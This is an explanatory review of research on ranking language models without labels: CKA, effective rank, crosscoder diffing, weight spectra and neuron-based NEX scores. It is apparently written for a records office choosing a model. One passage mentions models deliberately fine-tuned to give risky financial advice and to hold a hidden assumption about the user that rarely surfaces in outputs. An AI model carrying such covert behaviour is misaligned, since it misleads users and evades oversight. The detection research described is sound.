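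Third, the revision changed the formulas for effective rank and the participation ratio by dividing each by the number of available dimensions. This can reverse a comparison between models. A model that uses 40 of 4,000 dimensions scores higher than one that uses 20 of 900 before the division (40 against 20), but lower after it (0.010 against 0.022). Figures from the two versions are therefore not comparable, and neither are statements about which models are compact. The earlier version described Mistral-7B's hidden states as among the most compact of the eight models, while the revision describes its participation ratio as moderate.

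Earlier text also named Mistral-7B as the best model on the pattern task in one passage and Qwen-7B in another. The advice to choose Qwen-7B for symbolic work depends on which is right. An office that wants to use the profiles should take the values and the task scores from the current version, or run the public code itself.

The revision makes the proposal easier to test. It adds the outside tasks and the size control, and reports results that go against the original claims, including rankings that change with the text collection or the method of summarising. This leaves a modest claim that, among eight models, compact hidden states in the last layer were associated with higher scores on one synthetic task.

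### Do different profiles mean different reasoning?

Chakraborty and colleagues interpret contrasting profiles as a sign that models use different reasoning strategies. They could be right even if the profiles didn't predict test scores, and the difference would matter to an office that wanted two models to check each other's work. Their interpretation requires that the shape of a model's hidden states be reliably connected to how the model reaches an answer.

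Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested a closely related assumption. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions to 16 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. For most of the analysis they used the 14 smaller models, which form 91 pairs. They measured how similar two models' hidden states were with centred kernel alignment, or CKA:

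CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y hold the two models' hidden states at the last token of each problem, with one row per problem and each column's average subtracted. The bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If each hidden state were a single number, CKA would be the squared correlation between the two models' numbers. In general, it is close to 1 when both models place the same problems close together and the same problems far apart, and close to 0 when their arrangements are unrelated. Rotating a model's space or scaling it uniformly doesn't change CKA.

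Usama and Chang split each model at the first layer whose hidden state let a small classifier predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA similarity between models was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it, and the drop was larger than 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs. The models represented the problems in similar ways at first, then diverged as they moved towards an answer.

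In the middle layers, the similarity between two models, measured by CKA, averaged 0.951 on problems where they gave different answers and 0.906 where they gave the same one. It was highest, at 0.959, where both were wrong. In school mathematics, similarity was higher on problems that most models solved (0.89) than on those that most missed (0.76), whereas in the other three subjects it was lower or about the same. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike, but they offer this explanation after seeing the results.

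Much of the similarity may have little to do with learning, because models with random, untrained weights were more alike than trained ones. The untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for the trained models in the same comparison.

The gaps between groups of problems are weaker evidence than the drop between layers, because CKA tends to rise when there are few problems relative to the length of the vectors, and the groups differed in size. Strangely, Qwen2.5-14B also scored lower (51.0%) than the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B (55.0%), which may mean that the marking missed correct answers. Both the difficulty groups and the choice of splitting layer depend on that marking. The drop between layers, from 0.875 to 0.274, is large enough that some mismarked answers are unlikely to explain all of it.

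These results show only that similar hidden states don't imply similar reasoning. Chakraborty and colleagues need different hidden states to imply different reasoning. That doesn't follow either, because two models with identical answers can have very different profiles. The profile also comes from the last layer, in the part of the network where Usama and Chang found that almost every pair of models diverges. An office should therefore expect any two models on its list to differ there, even if they would serve it equally well.

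Two models could also spread their hidden states over the same number of dimensions but arrange the problems within them in unrelated ways. They would have the same participation ratio and a CKA near 0, so matching profiles are no evidence that two models reason alike.

Usama and Chang tested whether models use the information in their hidden states. They trained a classifier to predict one model's correctness and applied it to another model's hidden states. It was right 66% of the time, slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. They then removed the directions the classifier relied on and had the models answer again. On 224 problems that most models had solved, only 5.5% of the answers changed. So a direction can contain information about the answer but contribute little to producing it. The participation ratio counts the variance along every direction,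 whether or not the model uses that direction.

### Finding the specific differences

Model diffing is a more direct way to learn how two models differ, because it aims to identify particular features that are stronger in one of them. Gemma-2-9b-it is a good case. *SimPO* (2024) describes a way of fine-tuning a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and applies it to this model. The best fine-tuned variant had nearly the same accuracy as the original, scoring 88.0 against 87.4 on school mathematics and 72.2 against 72.7 on MMLU. Yet the variant ranked 25th and the original 36th on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' replies.

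Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, asked whether the variant had become more capable or only more appealing to voters. They used a crosscoder, a small network trained on the hidden states of both models at once. It learns a shared list of features and approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few of them:

hidden state in model A ≈ Σ fᵢ aᵢ

hidden state in model B ≈ Σ fᵢ bᵢ

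Here fᵢ is how active feature i is on a given token, and aᵢ and bᵢ are its directions in the two models. If bᵢ is long and aᵢ is close to zero, the feature belongs mainly to model B. The researcher then reads texts on which the feature is active and labels it, for example as "refuses a dangerous request".

By this method, the fine-tuning strengthened features for following instructions (+151.7%), handling several languages (+43.8%) and safety (+32.8%). It weakened features for self-reference (−44.1%) and managing hallucinations (−68.5%). Unlike a change in effective rank, these results suggest what to test next. An office considering the variant would want to check whether it invents more facts than the original. The percentages describe features, not behaviour, so the 68.5% fall does not show that the variant hallucinates more often.

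The labels also depend on how the crosscoder was trained. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* reports that the usual training penalty can make a concept look unique to the fine-tuned model when both models have it. The penalty favours short directions, so a concept weakly present in the original model can shrink to nothing there and appear new. This problem was severe when comparing the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. A different training rule greatly reduced it and yielded features for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal. Changing these features also changed the model's behaviour, which is stronger evidence than a correlation across eight models.

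In preliminary work at Anthropic, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that features exclusive to one model tend to be active on many texts and to mix several meanings (*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*). This makes the features a buyer would most want to understand hard to label.

The two Gemma models also share nearly all of their training, whereas the records office is comparing models from different developers. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the method to models with different designs, but this is a first step that still needs to be validated with other methods.

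Much simpler comparisons may be enough. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods that need only two models' answers, in this case to 1,000 real user prompts. In one, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, and a program groups the recurring ones and summarises each group. In the other, a separate "reader" model processes the answers, and the researchers look for features in the reader that are active more often on one model's text. They then checked the proposed differences on 500 new prompts.

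The simpler method did about as well. On a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned to give risky financial advice, both methods detected the harmful advice, but only the simpler one detected that the fine-tuned model's answers were far shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496. On two releases of a Gemini model, both methods showed that the newer one used more tables. A direct count confirmed this, with tables in 13.9% of answers, up from 0.7%. An office could run such a comparison on its own prompts, with commercial or open-weight models, and staff could read the results without knowing linear algebra.

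Both methods failed on a version of Gemma fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. Its answers to these prompts almost never showed the assumption, so there was little in the text to detect. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it. A city office would want to know about such an assumption before using the model to write to residents. A latent profile would be little help, because a change in entropy or spread would not show what the model had assumed.

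## Can the geometry of weights and hidden states rank models?

Latent profiles have been compared with performance in only eight models, but effective rank and the participation ratio are older measures, and other researchers have tested them on many more models. Some related measures use only a model's weights, so the records office could compute them without running the model. Many of these measures track quality among similar models, but they are much less reliable when the models come from developers who train in different ways, as the office's candidates do.

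### From RankMe to Diff-eRank

Some image models learn from unlabelled pictures and turn each picture into a vector for other programs to use. A developer with no labels can't compare these models by accuracy. RankMe, published in 2023, instead uses the effective rank of the vectors and treats a higher value as better. *Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) gives RankMe's formula as the exponential of the entropy of the normalised singular values.

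Two papers can report different effective ranks for the same vectors if one uses singular values and the other uses the eigenvalues in a latent profile. A singular value measures how far the cloud of vectors extends in one direction, while an eigenvalue measures variance, which grows with the square of that distance. Suppose a cloud has only two directions and extends three times as far in one as in the other. The singular values have shares of 0.75 and 0.25, which gives an effective rank of 1.75. The variances have shares of 0.9 and 0.1, which gives 1.38.

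Wei, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Diff-eRank*, applied the idea to language models with the opposite expectation. They reasoned that training removes redundant information, so a good model's hidden states should occupy fewer dimensions than those of an untrained copy. For a text x,

Diff-eRank(x) = eRank(Σ₀(x)) − eRank(Σ₁(x))

Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the covariance matrices of the last layer's hidden states in the untrained and the trained model. Before computing them, the tester subtracts the average hidden state and scales every vector to length 1, so that no long vector dominates. For a collection of texts, the tester averages the entropies before taking the exponential.

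Wei and colleagues tested models from one family, OPT, on OpenBookQA, which covers school science, and PIQA, which covers everyday physical reasoning:

| OPT model | OpenBookQA accuracy | Diff-eRank | PIQA accuracy | Diff-eRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 27.6% | 1.41 | 61.9% | 4.65 |
| 1.3B | 33.2% | 2.14 | 71.4% | 6.29 |
| 2.7B | 37.0% | 2.34 | 73.3% | 6.77 |
| 6.7B | 36.0% | 2.28 | 75.6% | 6.95 |
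| 13B | 36.6% | 3.03 | 76.7% | 7.27 |

On PIQA, ranking the models by size, accuracy or Diff-eRank gives the same order. On OpenBookQA, the Spearman correlation with accuracy is 0.9 for Diff-eRank and 0.7 for size, but the Diff-eRank and size rankings differ only in the order of the 2.7B and 6.7B models. Diff-eRank also rose with model size on four other text collections, and so did the improvement in next-token prediction over the untrained copy.

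Wei and colleagues claim this link only for models of different sizes within one family, where a buyer could use the parameter count instead. The benchmark test also needed labelled data, because each input combined a question with its correct answer. The office would have to build an untrained copy of every candidate on its list to use the measure.

### Evidence from 52 image models

*On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026) reports the broadest positive result. Yadav took 52 image classifiers from 13 families, with accuracies from 58.1% to 85.8%, and computed the participation ratio of their last-layer vectors, without dividing by the number of available dimensions. Models with higher ratios tended to be more accurate. The correlation was 0.50 with pictures from ImageNet, the collection the models were trained on, and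 0.64 with pictures from CIFAR-10. With parameter count held constant, they rose to 0.67 and 0.75.

Yadav also compared the last layer with the first:

compression = log(last-layer participation ratio / first-layer participation ratio)

A fall from 100 dimensions to 10 gives −2.3. On ImageNet pictures, this measure's correlation with accuracy was −0.65, or −0.71 with size held constant, so models that reduced the number of dimensions more tended to be more accurate.

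Size therefore does not explain these results. But the 13 families also differ in design and training method, and Yadav did not control for either.

In text models, the relationship reversed. Yadav fine-tuned eight encoders, models that turn a whole text into a vector, to label film reviews as positive or negative. A lower participation ratio went with higher accuracy, with a correlation of −0.96, or −0.90 with size held constant. ELECTRA-base scored 95.3% with a ratio of 1.27, and BERT-tiny scored 83.5% with a ratio of 4.43. The number of classes may explain the reversal, since one direction is enough to separate two kinds of review, whereas ImageNet has a thousand classes. If so, a tester would need to know what a model was trained to do before judging whether a high ratio was good or bad.

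Yadav also measured 15 models that write text, from the GPT-2, OPT, Qwen, SmolLM and Phi families, and reports a correlation of 0.69 between compression and "representation quality". Yadav defines quality as the last layer's participation ratio, which is also part of the compression formula, so the two would tend to rise together anyway. This part of the study did not measure accuracy. A high ratio also seems a doubtful sign of quality, because OPT-125M, one of the smallest models, had the highest at 40.7, compared with 21.2 for OPT-1.3B and 18.2 for the much newer SmolLM3-3B.

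To test for cause and effect, Yadav added random noise to the last hidden layer of three image models. The participation ratio rose and accuracy fell, with a correlation of −0.94 between the changes. But noise destroys information directly, so it could lower accuracy even if the ratio had no effect. In ResNet18 the ratio rose from 9.8 to about 229 while accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. DenseNet121's ratio rose by 666, about three times as much, and its accuracy fell by 75.7 points.

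### 108 language models trained for comparison

Existing models differ in so many ways that a correlation between geometry and accuracy is hard to interpret. For *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 models of their own, using 18 combinations of settings at each of six sizes from 4 to 75 million parameters. They varied the amount of training text, the batch size (how many pieces of text the model processes before each update), the learning rate (how large each update is) and weight decay (how strongly training shrinks the weights).

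Kulkarni and colleagues mainly studied the output matrix, the fixed weights that turn the last hidden state into a score for each token. It has one row per token in the vocabulary. They also measured the last layer's hidden state at the final token of each text. This is closer to a latent profile, which pools the hidden states of all the tokens in a text.

The table shows how the effective rank of each correlated with loss, the average error in predicting the next token. Lower loss is better, so a negative correlation means that models with a higher effective rank tended to do better.

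| Adjustment | Output matrix | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.70 | 0.77 |
| Size and amount of training text | −0.21 | −0.01 |
| A standard formula predicting loss from size and text | −0.72 | 0.73 |
| All training settings | −0.13 | −0.12 |

Without any adjustment, both correlations look strong but have opposite signs. The positive one for hidden states probably reflects vector length, which also affects latent profiles. The smallest models have 64 numbers per vector and the largest 768, so a small model can score higher while predicting text badly. Chakraborty and colleagues found a similar pattern in eight models, where compact hidden states correlated with higher benchmark scores before any control for size.

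The simpler adjustment for size and training text, in the second row, removes most of the correlation for the output matrix and nearly all of it for hidden states. Kulkarni and colleagues take the third row as evidence that geometry contains information beyond those two quantities, but that row adjusts for them with a formula that may just fit these models badly. With all the training settings held constant, both correlations are close to zero. A second analysis of the output matrix gives −0.26 instead of −0.13, which is still weak.

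Kulkarni and colleagues also tested whether effective rank improved predictions for models left out of the fitting. Their baseline predicted each model's loss from its size, training text and computing budget. Adding the output matrix's effective rank reduced the explained share of variation by 0.003, and adding that of the hidden states increased it by 0.009, so neither would help a buyer who already knew the basic facts about a model. They also tried two other measures of the output matrix's shape. The average angle between its rows added only 0.001. Isotropy, which measures how evenly the rows point in all directions, added 0.029 and still had a correlation of −0.28 with loss when all the training settings were held constant. On program code, that correlation was only −0.16 and not statistically significant.

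The output matrix's effective rank is only loosely linked to loss. It ranged from 40% to 80% of the maximum among the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, and from 10% to 80% among the 4-million-parameter models with a loss near 6.5.

### What effective rank did and did not predict

A very low effective rank gave a useful warning only about quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. In the smallest models, a lower effective rank in the output matrix almost always went with a higher loss after quantisation. Some models with 4 million parameters, trained with little weight decay, had an extremely low effective rank but still predicted text well until quantisation severely damaged them. The pattern was weaker at 28 million parameters and inconsistent at 75 million. Across all 108 models, the correlation between effective rank and loss after quantisation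 was −0.21 once Kulkarni and colleagues controlled for the training settings.

On new kinds of text, such as program code, the models' ordinary loss predicted their performance much better than effective rank did. That loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so, like effective rank, it doesn't require labelled answers.

Effective rank did not reliably predict results after fine-tuning on Python code or mathematical web pages either. The best models tended to have a high effective rank in the output matrix, but others with equal or higher values did much worse. The effective rank of hidden states was a slightly better predictor, adding 0.07 to the share of variation explained for Python and 0.03 for mathematics. After fine-tuning, the models had similar losses on their original text regardless of their effective rank.

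Earlier researchers blamed low effective rank for small Pythia models getting worse late in training. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 14-million-parameter model to match Pythia-14M in almost every respect. Pythia's loss rose as its effective rank dropped sharply, but the new model showed neither change. Another version, trained on less text with small batches, ended with a low effective rank and no rise in loss. A low effective rank therefore does not by itself mean that training has gone wrong.

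### How training settings change the geometry

The controlled models also show why effective rank and performance can separate:

| Change in training | Effective rank of output matrix | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | rises | falls, then rises |
| Stronger weight decay | rises | rises in the smallest models, can fall in larger ones |
| Higher learning rate at the end of training | rises | rises |
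| More training text | rises | falls |

Batch size probably affects effective rank through word frequency. In a small batch, common tokens dominate the update and push many rows of the output matrix in the same direction. A larger batch averages over more text and keeps the rows more varied. Beyond a certain size, however, the averaging hides finer detail and the loss rises, so a developer can raise the effective rank and make the model worse.

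The extra training text may have had little to do with the increase in effective rank in the last row. Kulkarni and colleagues kept the number of updates the same by using larger batches when training on more text, from 32 for 8 billion tokens to 512 for 128 billion, and larger batches raise the effective rank on their own.

Design choices also affect effective rank. Some developers use one matrix both to look up token vectors and to score the next token. In a 28-million-parameter model, sharing the matrix raised its effective rank from 74% to 81% of the maximum and raised the loss slightly, from 4.97 to 5.00. At 75 million parameters, sharing raised the effective rank from 85% to 88% but lowered the loss from 4.62 to 4.59.

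Kulkarni and colleagues advise against using these measures to select models or predict their performance. They recommend using the measures to study training, comparing only models trained under matched settings and also testing those models on real tasks. The office cannot meet the requirement for matched settings because its candidates come from developers who chose their own batch sizes, weight decay and training text, and who may not have published all of these choices.

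The main weakness of this evidence is that the models are small. The largest has about a hundredth of the parameters of the office's candidates. With the training settings held constant, the correlation between the output matrix's effective rank and loss grew stronger with size, from 0.02 at 4 million parameters to −0.26 at 40 million and −0.48 at 75 million. Only the last was statistically significant, and each estimate comes from 18 models. The trend might continue in larger models, or it might reflect the choice of batch sizes, which were more often too large for the small models. Either way, the office would be comparing models trained under different settings.

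### Measuring weights without any text

A tester who computes a measure from the weights alone avoids the question of which texts to use, which affected the rankings in latent profiles. The best-known measures of this kind describe the eigenvalues u of WᵀW, where W is one of the model's weight matrices. In trained networks, the large eigenvalues often roughly follow a power law:

ρ(u) ∝ u^(−α), for u above a chosen minimum

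Here ρ(u) is the density of eigenvalues of size u. Each time u doubles, the density falls to a quarter if α is 2 and to a sixteenth if α is 4. A low α therefore means a heavy tail, with relatively many very large eigenvalues. According to heavy-tailed self-regularisation, the theory behind the measure, the tail comes from complex correlations that the weights acquire during training.

In *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*, Loftus (2026) tested α in two experiments on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. In the first, Loftus replaced a share of the training labels with random ones, from none to all of them in 21 steps, and trained three networks at each step. In the second, Loftus kept every label correct and tried 180 combinations of width, depth, learning rate and weight decay.

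The table gives R², the share of variation in test accuracy that each measure explained. Loftus predicted each case from a line fitted to all the others.

| Measure | Random labels added | Training settings changed |
|---|---|---|
| α of a middle layer | 0.984 | 0.167 |
| Effective rank of the same layer | 0.750 | 0.094 |
| Overall size of the weights | 0.044 | 0.219 |

In the first experiment, α predicted accuracy almost perfectly. A network that has to memorise random labels changes its weights in many directions, which makes the tail lighter and raises α. In the second, α did slightly worse than the overall size of the weights, and no measure did well. Accuracy ranged only from 91.1% to 98.6% in that experiment, so there was less variation to predict.

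The office's choice is closer to the second experiment, because competing models usually differ in settings and design, and none of their developers trains on randomly scrambled answers. The value of α is also imprecise. For one typical network, Loftus got values from 1.47 to 1.87, depending on the chosen starting point of the tail. Two testers would have to agree on that starting point before comparing models.

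### A newer score based on free energy

*Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026) compared the older weight measures on two sets of image models. The first set used the original weights of the ResNet, VGG and DenseNet families. Several measures based on the size of the eigenvalues correlated strongly with accuracy, although α alone was a poor predictor. The second set covered more families and used the latest weights available in torchvision in May 2026. The older measures no longer predicted accuracy across families, or even among the ResNets.

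Wilson and colleagues suggest that the newer weights were tuned so finely for performance that they may be over-regularised, meaning that training restrained them too much for these measures to work. They have not tested this explanation. The failure among ResNets is still a reason to be cautious about measures validated on older models, because training the same designs in a new way seems to have been enough to break the link.

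Their replacement is a score derived from Bayesian statistics, called the free energy. For the last layer's weight matrix W, with m outputs,

F = (λ/2m) Tr(WᵀW) − (1/2m) log det(WᵀW) + ½ log(2π/λ)

Tr(WᵀW) is the sum of the eigenvalues, and log det(WᵀW) is the sum of their logarithms. The number λ sets how heavily the score penalises large weights. Choosing the λ that gives the lowest F simplifies the formula to

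F = constant + ½ log(arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues / geometric mean of the eigenvalues)

If all the eigenvalues are equal, the two means are equal and the second term is 0. The term is 0.11 for eigenvalues of 4 and 1, whose means are 2.5 and 2, and 0.38 for eigenvalues of 16 and 1, whose means are 8.5 and 4. In this form, a lower score means more even eigenvalues, so the score resembles the effective rank of the output matrix. Kulkarni and colleagues found that this rank depends on batch size and weight decay.

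The derivation assumes that the model reproduces its training answers exactly. Large language models do not, so for them the score has to be judged on its results. Wilson and colleagues report these Spearman correlations with accuracy:

| Models | Test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Image models from torchvision | ImageNet | −0.71 |
| Six Pythia models, 410M to 12B | LAMBADA | −0.66 |
| Six Qwen3.5 models, 2B to 397B | MMLU-Pro | −0.77 |

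The image result is the strongest because it covers many families and uses the newer weights. It leaves out vision transformers and models trained with dropout (randomly switching off some of a layer's inputs) before the last layer, because the score did not predict their accuracy.

The language results are much weaker than they look. With six models, a Spearman correlation must reach about −0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, and the correlations of −0.66 and −0.77 have p-values of about 0.18 and 0.10. The models in each family also differ greatly in size, so parameter count would probably rank them at least as well. Wilson and colleagues also had to use a variant of the formula because a language model's vocabulary is larger than its vectors are long. This variant does not strictly allow comparisons between models with different vector lengths, which the office's candidates may well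 have.

Within a single training run, the score correlated strongly with test loss, at 0.986 for Pythia-1B and 0.965 for Pythia-12B. For image models, Wilson and colleagues got similarly strong results only after setting λ from the point in training where test error was lowest. Finding that point requires labelled test data, so a developer could not yet have used the score alone to decide when to stop training.

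### When a correlation changes sign

A weak measure adds little to a buyer's decision, but one that points in the wrong direction can lead the buyer to the worst model on the list. Wilson and colleagues describe three such reversals:

| Measure | Usual direction | Opposite direction |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy of the last layer | ResNet and DenseNet models | ResNet, DenseNet and VGG models combined |
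| Free energy of attention weights during training | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-12B, in most layers |
| Overall size of the weights | image models | language models |

The VGG models use dropout, which may explain the first reversal. The second is harder to explain because both models belong to the Pythia family. The third comes from two earlier studies that Wilson and colleagues cite. The size of the weights correlated strongly with quality in image models but negatively in language models.

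A correlation can also be perfect within every family and still mislead a buyer who compares families. Suppose developer A's three models have effective ranks of 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70 and accuracies of 50%, 60% and 70%. Developer B's have effective ranks of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40 and accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. The correlation is 1 within each family but −0.28 across all six models. A buyer who picked the highest effective rank would get A's 70% model instead of B's 80% one. Differences in batch size or in whether the developer shares the output matrix could produce a gap in effective rank like the one between A and B.

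The office could correct for the gap if it knew each family's normal range. To find that range, it would need accuracy scores for several models from each developer, and by then it would already have scores for the models it was choosing between.

### Choosing a layer within one model

Comparing the layers of one model removes many of these problems, because the layers share a developer, training text and settings. The choice of layer matters when a program uses hidden states directly, for example to sort case files by topic, since the last layer is not always the best. Batra and colleagues used 25 models and 13 datasets to test whether geometry could find a good layer without labels.

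Their score, the Stable Geometry Index, favours layers that spread information over many directions, have few nearly empty directions and depart from a simple power law. It also slightly favours layers about four-fifths of the way through the model. They compared it with single measures on 383 combinations of encoder, dataset and method of reading the hidden states:

| Method of choosing a layer | Average gain over the last layer, in percentage points |
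|---|---|
| Best layer, found with labels | 3.00 |
| Stable Geometry Index | 1.20 |
| Effective rank or RankMe | 0.45 |
| Participation ratio | −0.71 |

The index recovered 40% of the possible gain. Effective rank helped a little, and without it the index did no better than always using the last layer. Choosing by participation ratio was worse than using the last layer, although the ratio comes from the same kind of data as effective rank. The gains were much smaller for models that write text, the type the office wants. For four small models of this type, the index gained only 0.11 points on multiple-choice questions.

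These results don't show which model is better, because the index rescales most of its parts across the layers of a single model before adding them up. The layer with the highest effective rank scores 1 and the layer with the lowest scores 0, whatever the actual values are, so a poor model and an excellent one can have identical scores. Ranking models requires a score that is comparable across models, and some researchers have tried to get one from neuron activity instead.

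Choosing a layer by its geometry is not always reliable either. *LAYERSCOPE* (Arcos-Holzinger, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) examined seven models that process video, some of which also process text. It calculated how much performance was lost by using the layer a measure picked instead of the best layer. No single measure consistently predicted performance. RankMe was the strongest for classifying and grouping videos, but it did not reliably find the best layer for every task. For matching a video to its description, measures that used the correct pairs of text and video explained the results better than measures of how close the text and video vectors were overall.

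If the records office built a program to sort files using a model's hidden states, it could use their geometry to narrow down which layers to try. It could then compare those layers directly on a few hundred labelled files, and use the same files to test whether another candidate model sorted them better.

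## Can neuron activity pick the best model without labelled answers?

To compare candidates on its own files, the office needs labels, meaning correct answers written by someone who knows the files. *NEX* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to rank models without labels, using the neurons that become active while each model works through a problem.

NEX is meant for models that reason in writing before they answer. Such a model can explore too little, by committing to its first idea, or too much, by trying one alternative after another. Chen and colleagues created models across this range by blending the weights of two versions of a Qwen3 model, one tuned to answer directly and one tuned to reason at length, in different proportions. Accuracy rose with exploration and then fell. Among 19 models with four billion parameters, it peaked at about 11.6 stretches of exploration per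 solution. Counting exploration therefore can't rank these models, so NEX tries to separate exploration that the model later uses from exploration that it abandons.

### From new neurons to a score

To score one model, a tester:

1. has the model write solutions to 100 problems and cuts each solution into blocks of 32 tokens
2. counts, in each block, the neurons that are active for the first time in that solution
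3. sorts the blocks into exploring stretches, where many new neurons appear, and exploiting stretches, where the model mostly reuses earlier ones
4. checks how active the neurons from each exploring stretch remain in the exploiting stretch that follows
5. gives each of these neurons a weight between −1 and 1, depending on how that check usually turns out
6. scores each solution by how much of its activity falls on neurons with positive weights, and averages the scores

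The count in step 2 covers only the 2,000 most active neurons for each token. If 640 neurons appear for the first time in a 32-token block, the rate is 20 per token. This rate tends to fall over a long solution because fewer unused neurons remain, so Chen and colleagues remove the trend before sorting the blocks. They sort them with a statistical model called a hidden Markov model. They give it two states with different typical rates, and a 95% chance that each block is in the same state as the one before. Two people labelled 2,858 of the resulting stretches from the text alone, and the sorting matched their labels 89.6% of the time.

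One solution to a puzzle about a painted cube shows both outcomes of step 4. At one point the model made a table, and the neurons that first appeared there accounted for 74% of the activity in the next stretch. At another point it tried a count, noticed a mistake and dropped it, and the neurons that first appeared there accounted for none of the next stretch's activity. Neurons gain credit if this share is above the median for the solution and new neurons then appear at a lower rate. Otherwise they lose credit. Stretches with unusually little exploration don't affect credit.

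If a neuron has gained m⁺ and lost m⁻ over all the problems, its weight is

w = tanh(ln(m⁺ / m⁻))

A neuron that gained three times as much as it lost has a weight of 0.8, and one that gained and lost equally has a weight of 0. The score of a solution is then

score = Σ bₖ max(wₖ, 0) / Σ bₖ |wₖ|

where bₖ is the total activity of neuron k. If neurons with a weight of 0.8 have a total activity of 50 and neurons with a weight of −0.4 have 25, the score is 40 / (40 + 10), or 0.8. None of these steps requires a correct answer.

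### Regret and hits

Selection regret is the accuracy of the best candidate minus the accuracy of the candidate that a criterion picks. Hit@3, in its usual meaning, is the share of cases in which the best candidate is among the criterion's top three. Here are six invented candidates and two invented scores, where 6 is the highest:

| Candidate | Accuracy | Score X | Score Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 1 | 2 |
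| B | 58% | 2 | 1 |
| C | 70% | 3 | 6 |
| D | 66% | 4 | 3 |
| E | 64% | 5 | 4 |
| F | 62% | 6 | 5 |

A buyer using score X would pick F, for a regret of 8 points, and the top three (F, E and D) do not include C, the best model. A buyer using score Y would pick C, for a regret of 0 and a hit. Both scores have the same correlation with accuracy, 0.63, because correlation depends on all six candidates and regret only on the top-ranked one. Score X puts the two weakest models in the right order but keeps rising after accuracy has peaked. Score Y reverses those two, but this doesn't change which model the buyer picks.

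Chen and colleagues tested NEX on four Qwen3 families, each with about 20 candidates, and five benchmarks, four of them in competition mathematics and one in science. This gives 20 pairs of family and benchmark:

| Score | Average correlation with accuracy | Average regret, in points | Hit@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEX | 0.778 | 2.67 | 7 of 20 |
| Length of the answer | 0.743 | 6.22 | 2 of 20 |
| Total entropy of the answer's tokens | 0.748 | 6.22 | 2 of 20 |
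| Average log-probability of the tokens | 0.074 | 8.96 | 0 of 20 |

Answer length correlates with accuracy almost as well as NEX does, but choosing a model by length gives more than twice the regret. Length probably fails in the same way as score X. Blends that reason longer are more accurate up to a point, and the candidate with the longest answers is past that point. Log-probability, a common measure of confidence, was nearly useless for ranking these models.

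The 20 pairs are weaker evidence for NEX's advantage than 20 independent picks would be. Chen and colleagues computed one NEX score per candidate, from the same 100 problems, and compared it with all five benchmarks. NEX therefore made only four picks, one per family, and the gap in regret could depend heavily on one or two of them. Average regret ranged from 0.90 points for Qwen3-4B to 5.70 for Qwen3-VL-4B. The benchmarks are also small. AIME24 has 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 points in a single run, which is more than NEX's overall average regret.

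Seven hits out of 20 is more than the three that random choice among 20 candidates would average, but the best model was outside the top three in the other 13 cases. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the best model was never in the top three, but the average regret was only 2.05 points, which suggests that several candidates were nearly as good as the best. Regret should matter more to a buyer, because a near miss and a very bad pick both count as misses under Hit@3.

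When Chen and colleagues credited every active neuron instead of only the new ones, the correlation fell to 0.673 and the regret rose to 3.83 points. The method needs little data, since 40 to 60 problems gave nearly the same results as 100.

### Moving neurons between models

A correlation can't show whether the neurons with positive weights help a model reason or merely tend to be active in models that reason well. Chen and colleagues tested this by copying neurons from the version of a model that reasons at length into the version that answers directly. They replaced the weights going into and out of each chosen neuron and measured accuracy again:

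| Model | Neurons with positive weights | Neurons with negative weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +7.77 points | −0.13 points |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | +1.99 points | −0.69 points |

Both groups of neurons came from the same reasoning model, but only those with positive weights improved the other version. This supports the idea that NEX finds neurons that contribute to the answer. By contrast, Usama and Chang changed few answers when they removed the directions that their classifier used to predict correctness.

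The experiment covers only two pairs of models, and the gain on the larger pair is small. Chen and colleagues report no test with randomly chosen neurons. If a random set of the same size also raised accuracy by several points, most of the gain would come from copying parts of a better reasoner, and the weights would matter mainly for avoiding the harmful parts. The result is also about which neurons matter within a model, so it doesn't show that NEX scores can rank models from different developers.

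### What a buyer could use NEX for

NEX suits a developer who has blended two models in 20 ways and wants to choose one. The blends have the same neurons in the same places, and the weights change gradually from one blend to the next. Chen and colleagues advise comparing scores mainly within one series of models. The records office's candidates come from different developers, so a score of 0.7 for one and 0.6 for another would describe unrelated sets of neurons. As with the geometric measures, a score that ranks models well within a family may not rank them well across families.

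The office's tasks are a poor fit too. A 60-token summary fills only two blocks, and Chen and colleagues warn that very short answers may contain too little exploring and exploiting to sort. The office could score its candidates on mathematics problems instead, but it would have to assume that the best mathematical reasoner also writes the best summaries.

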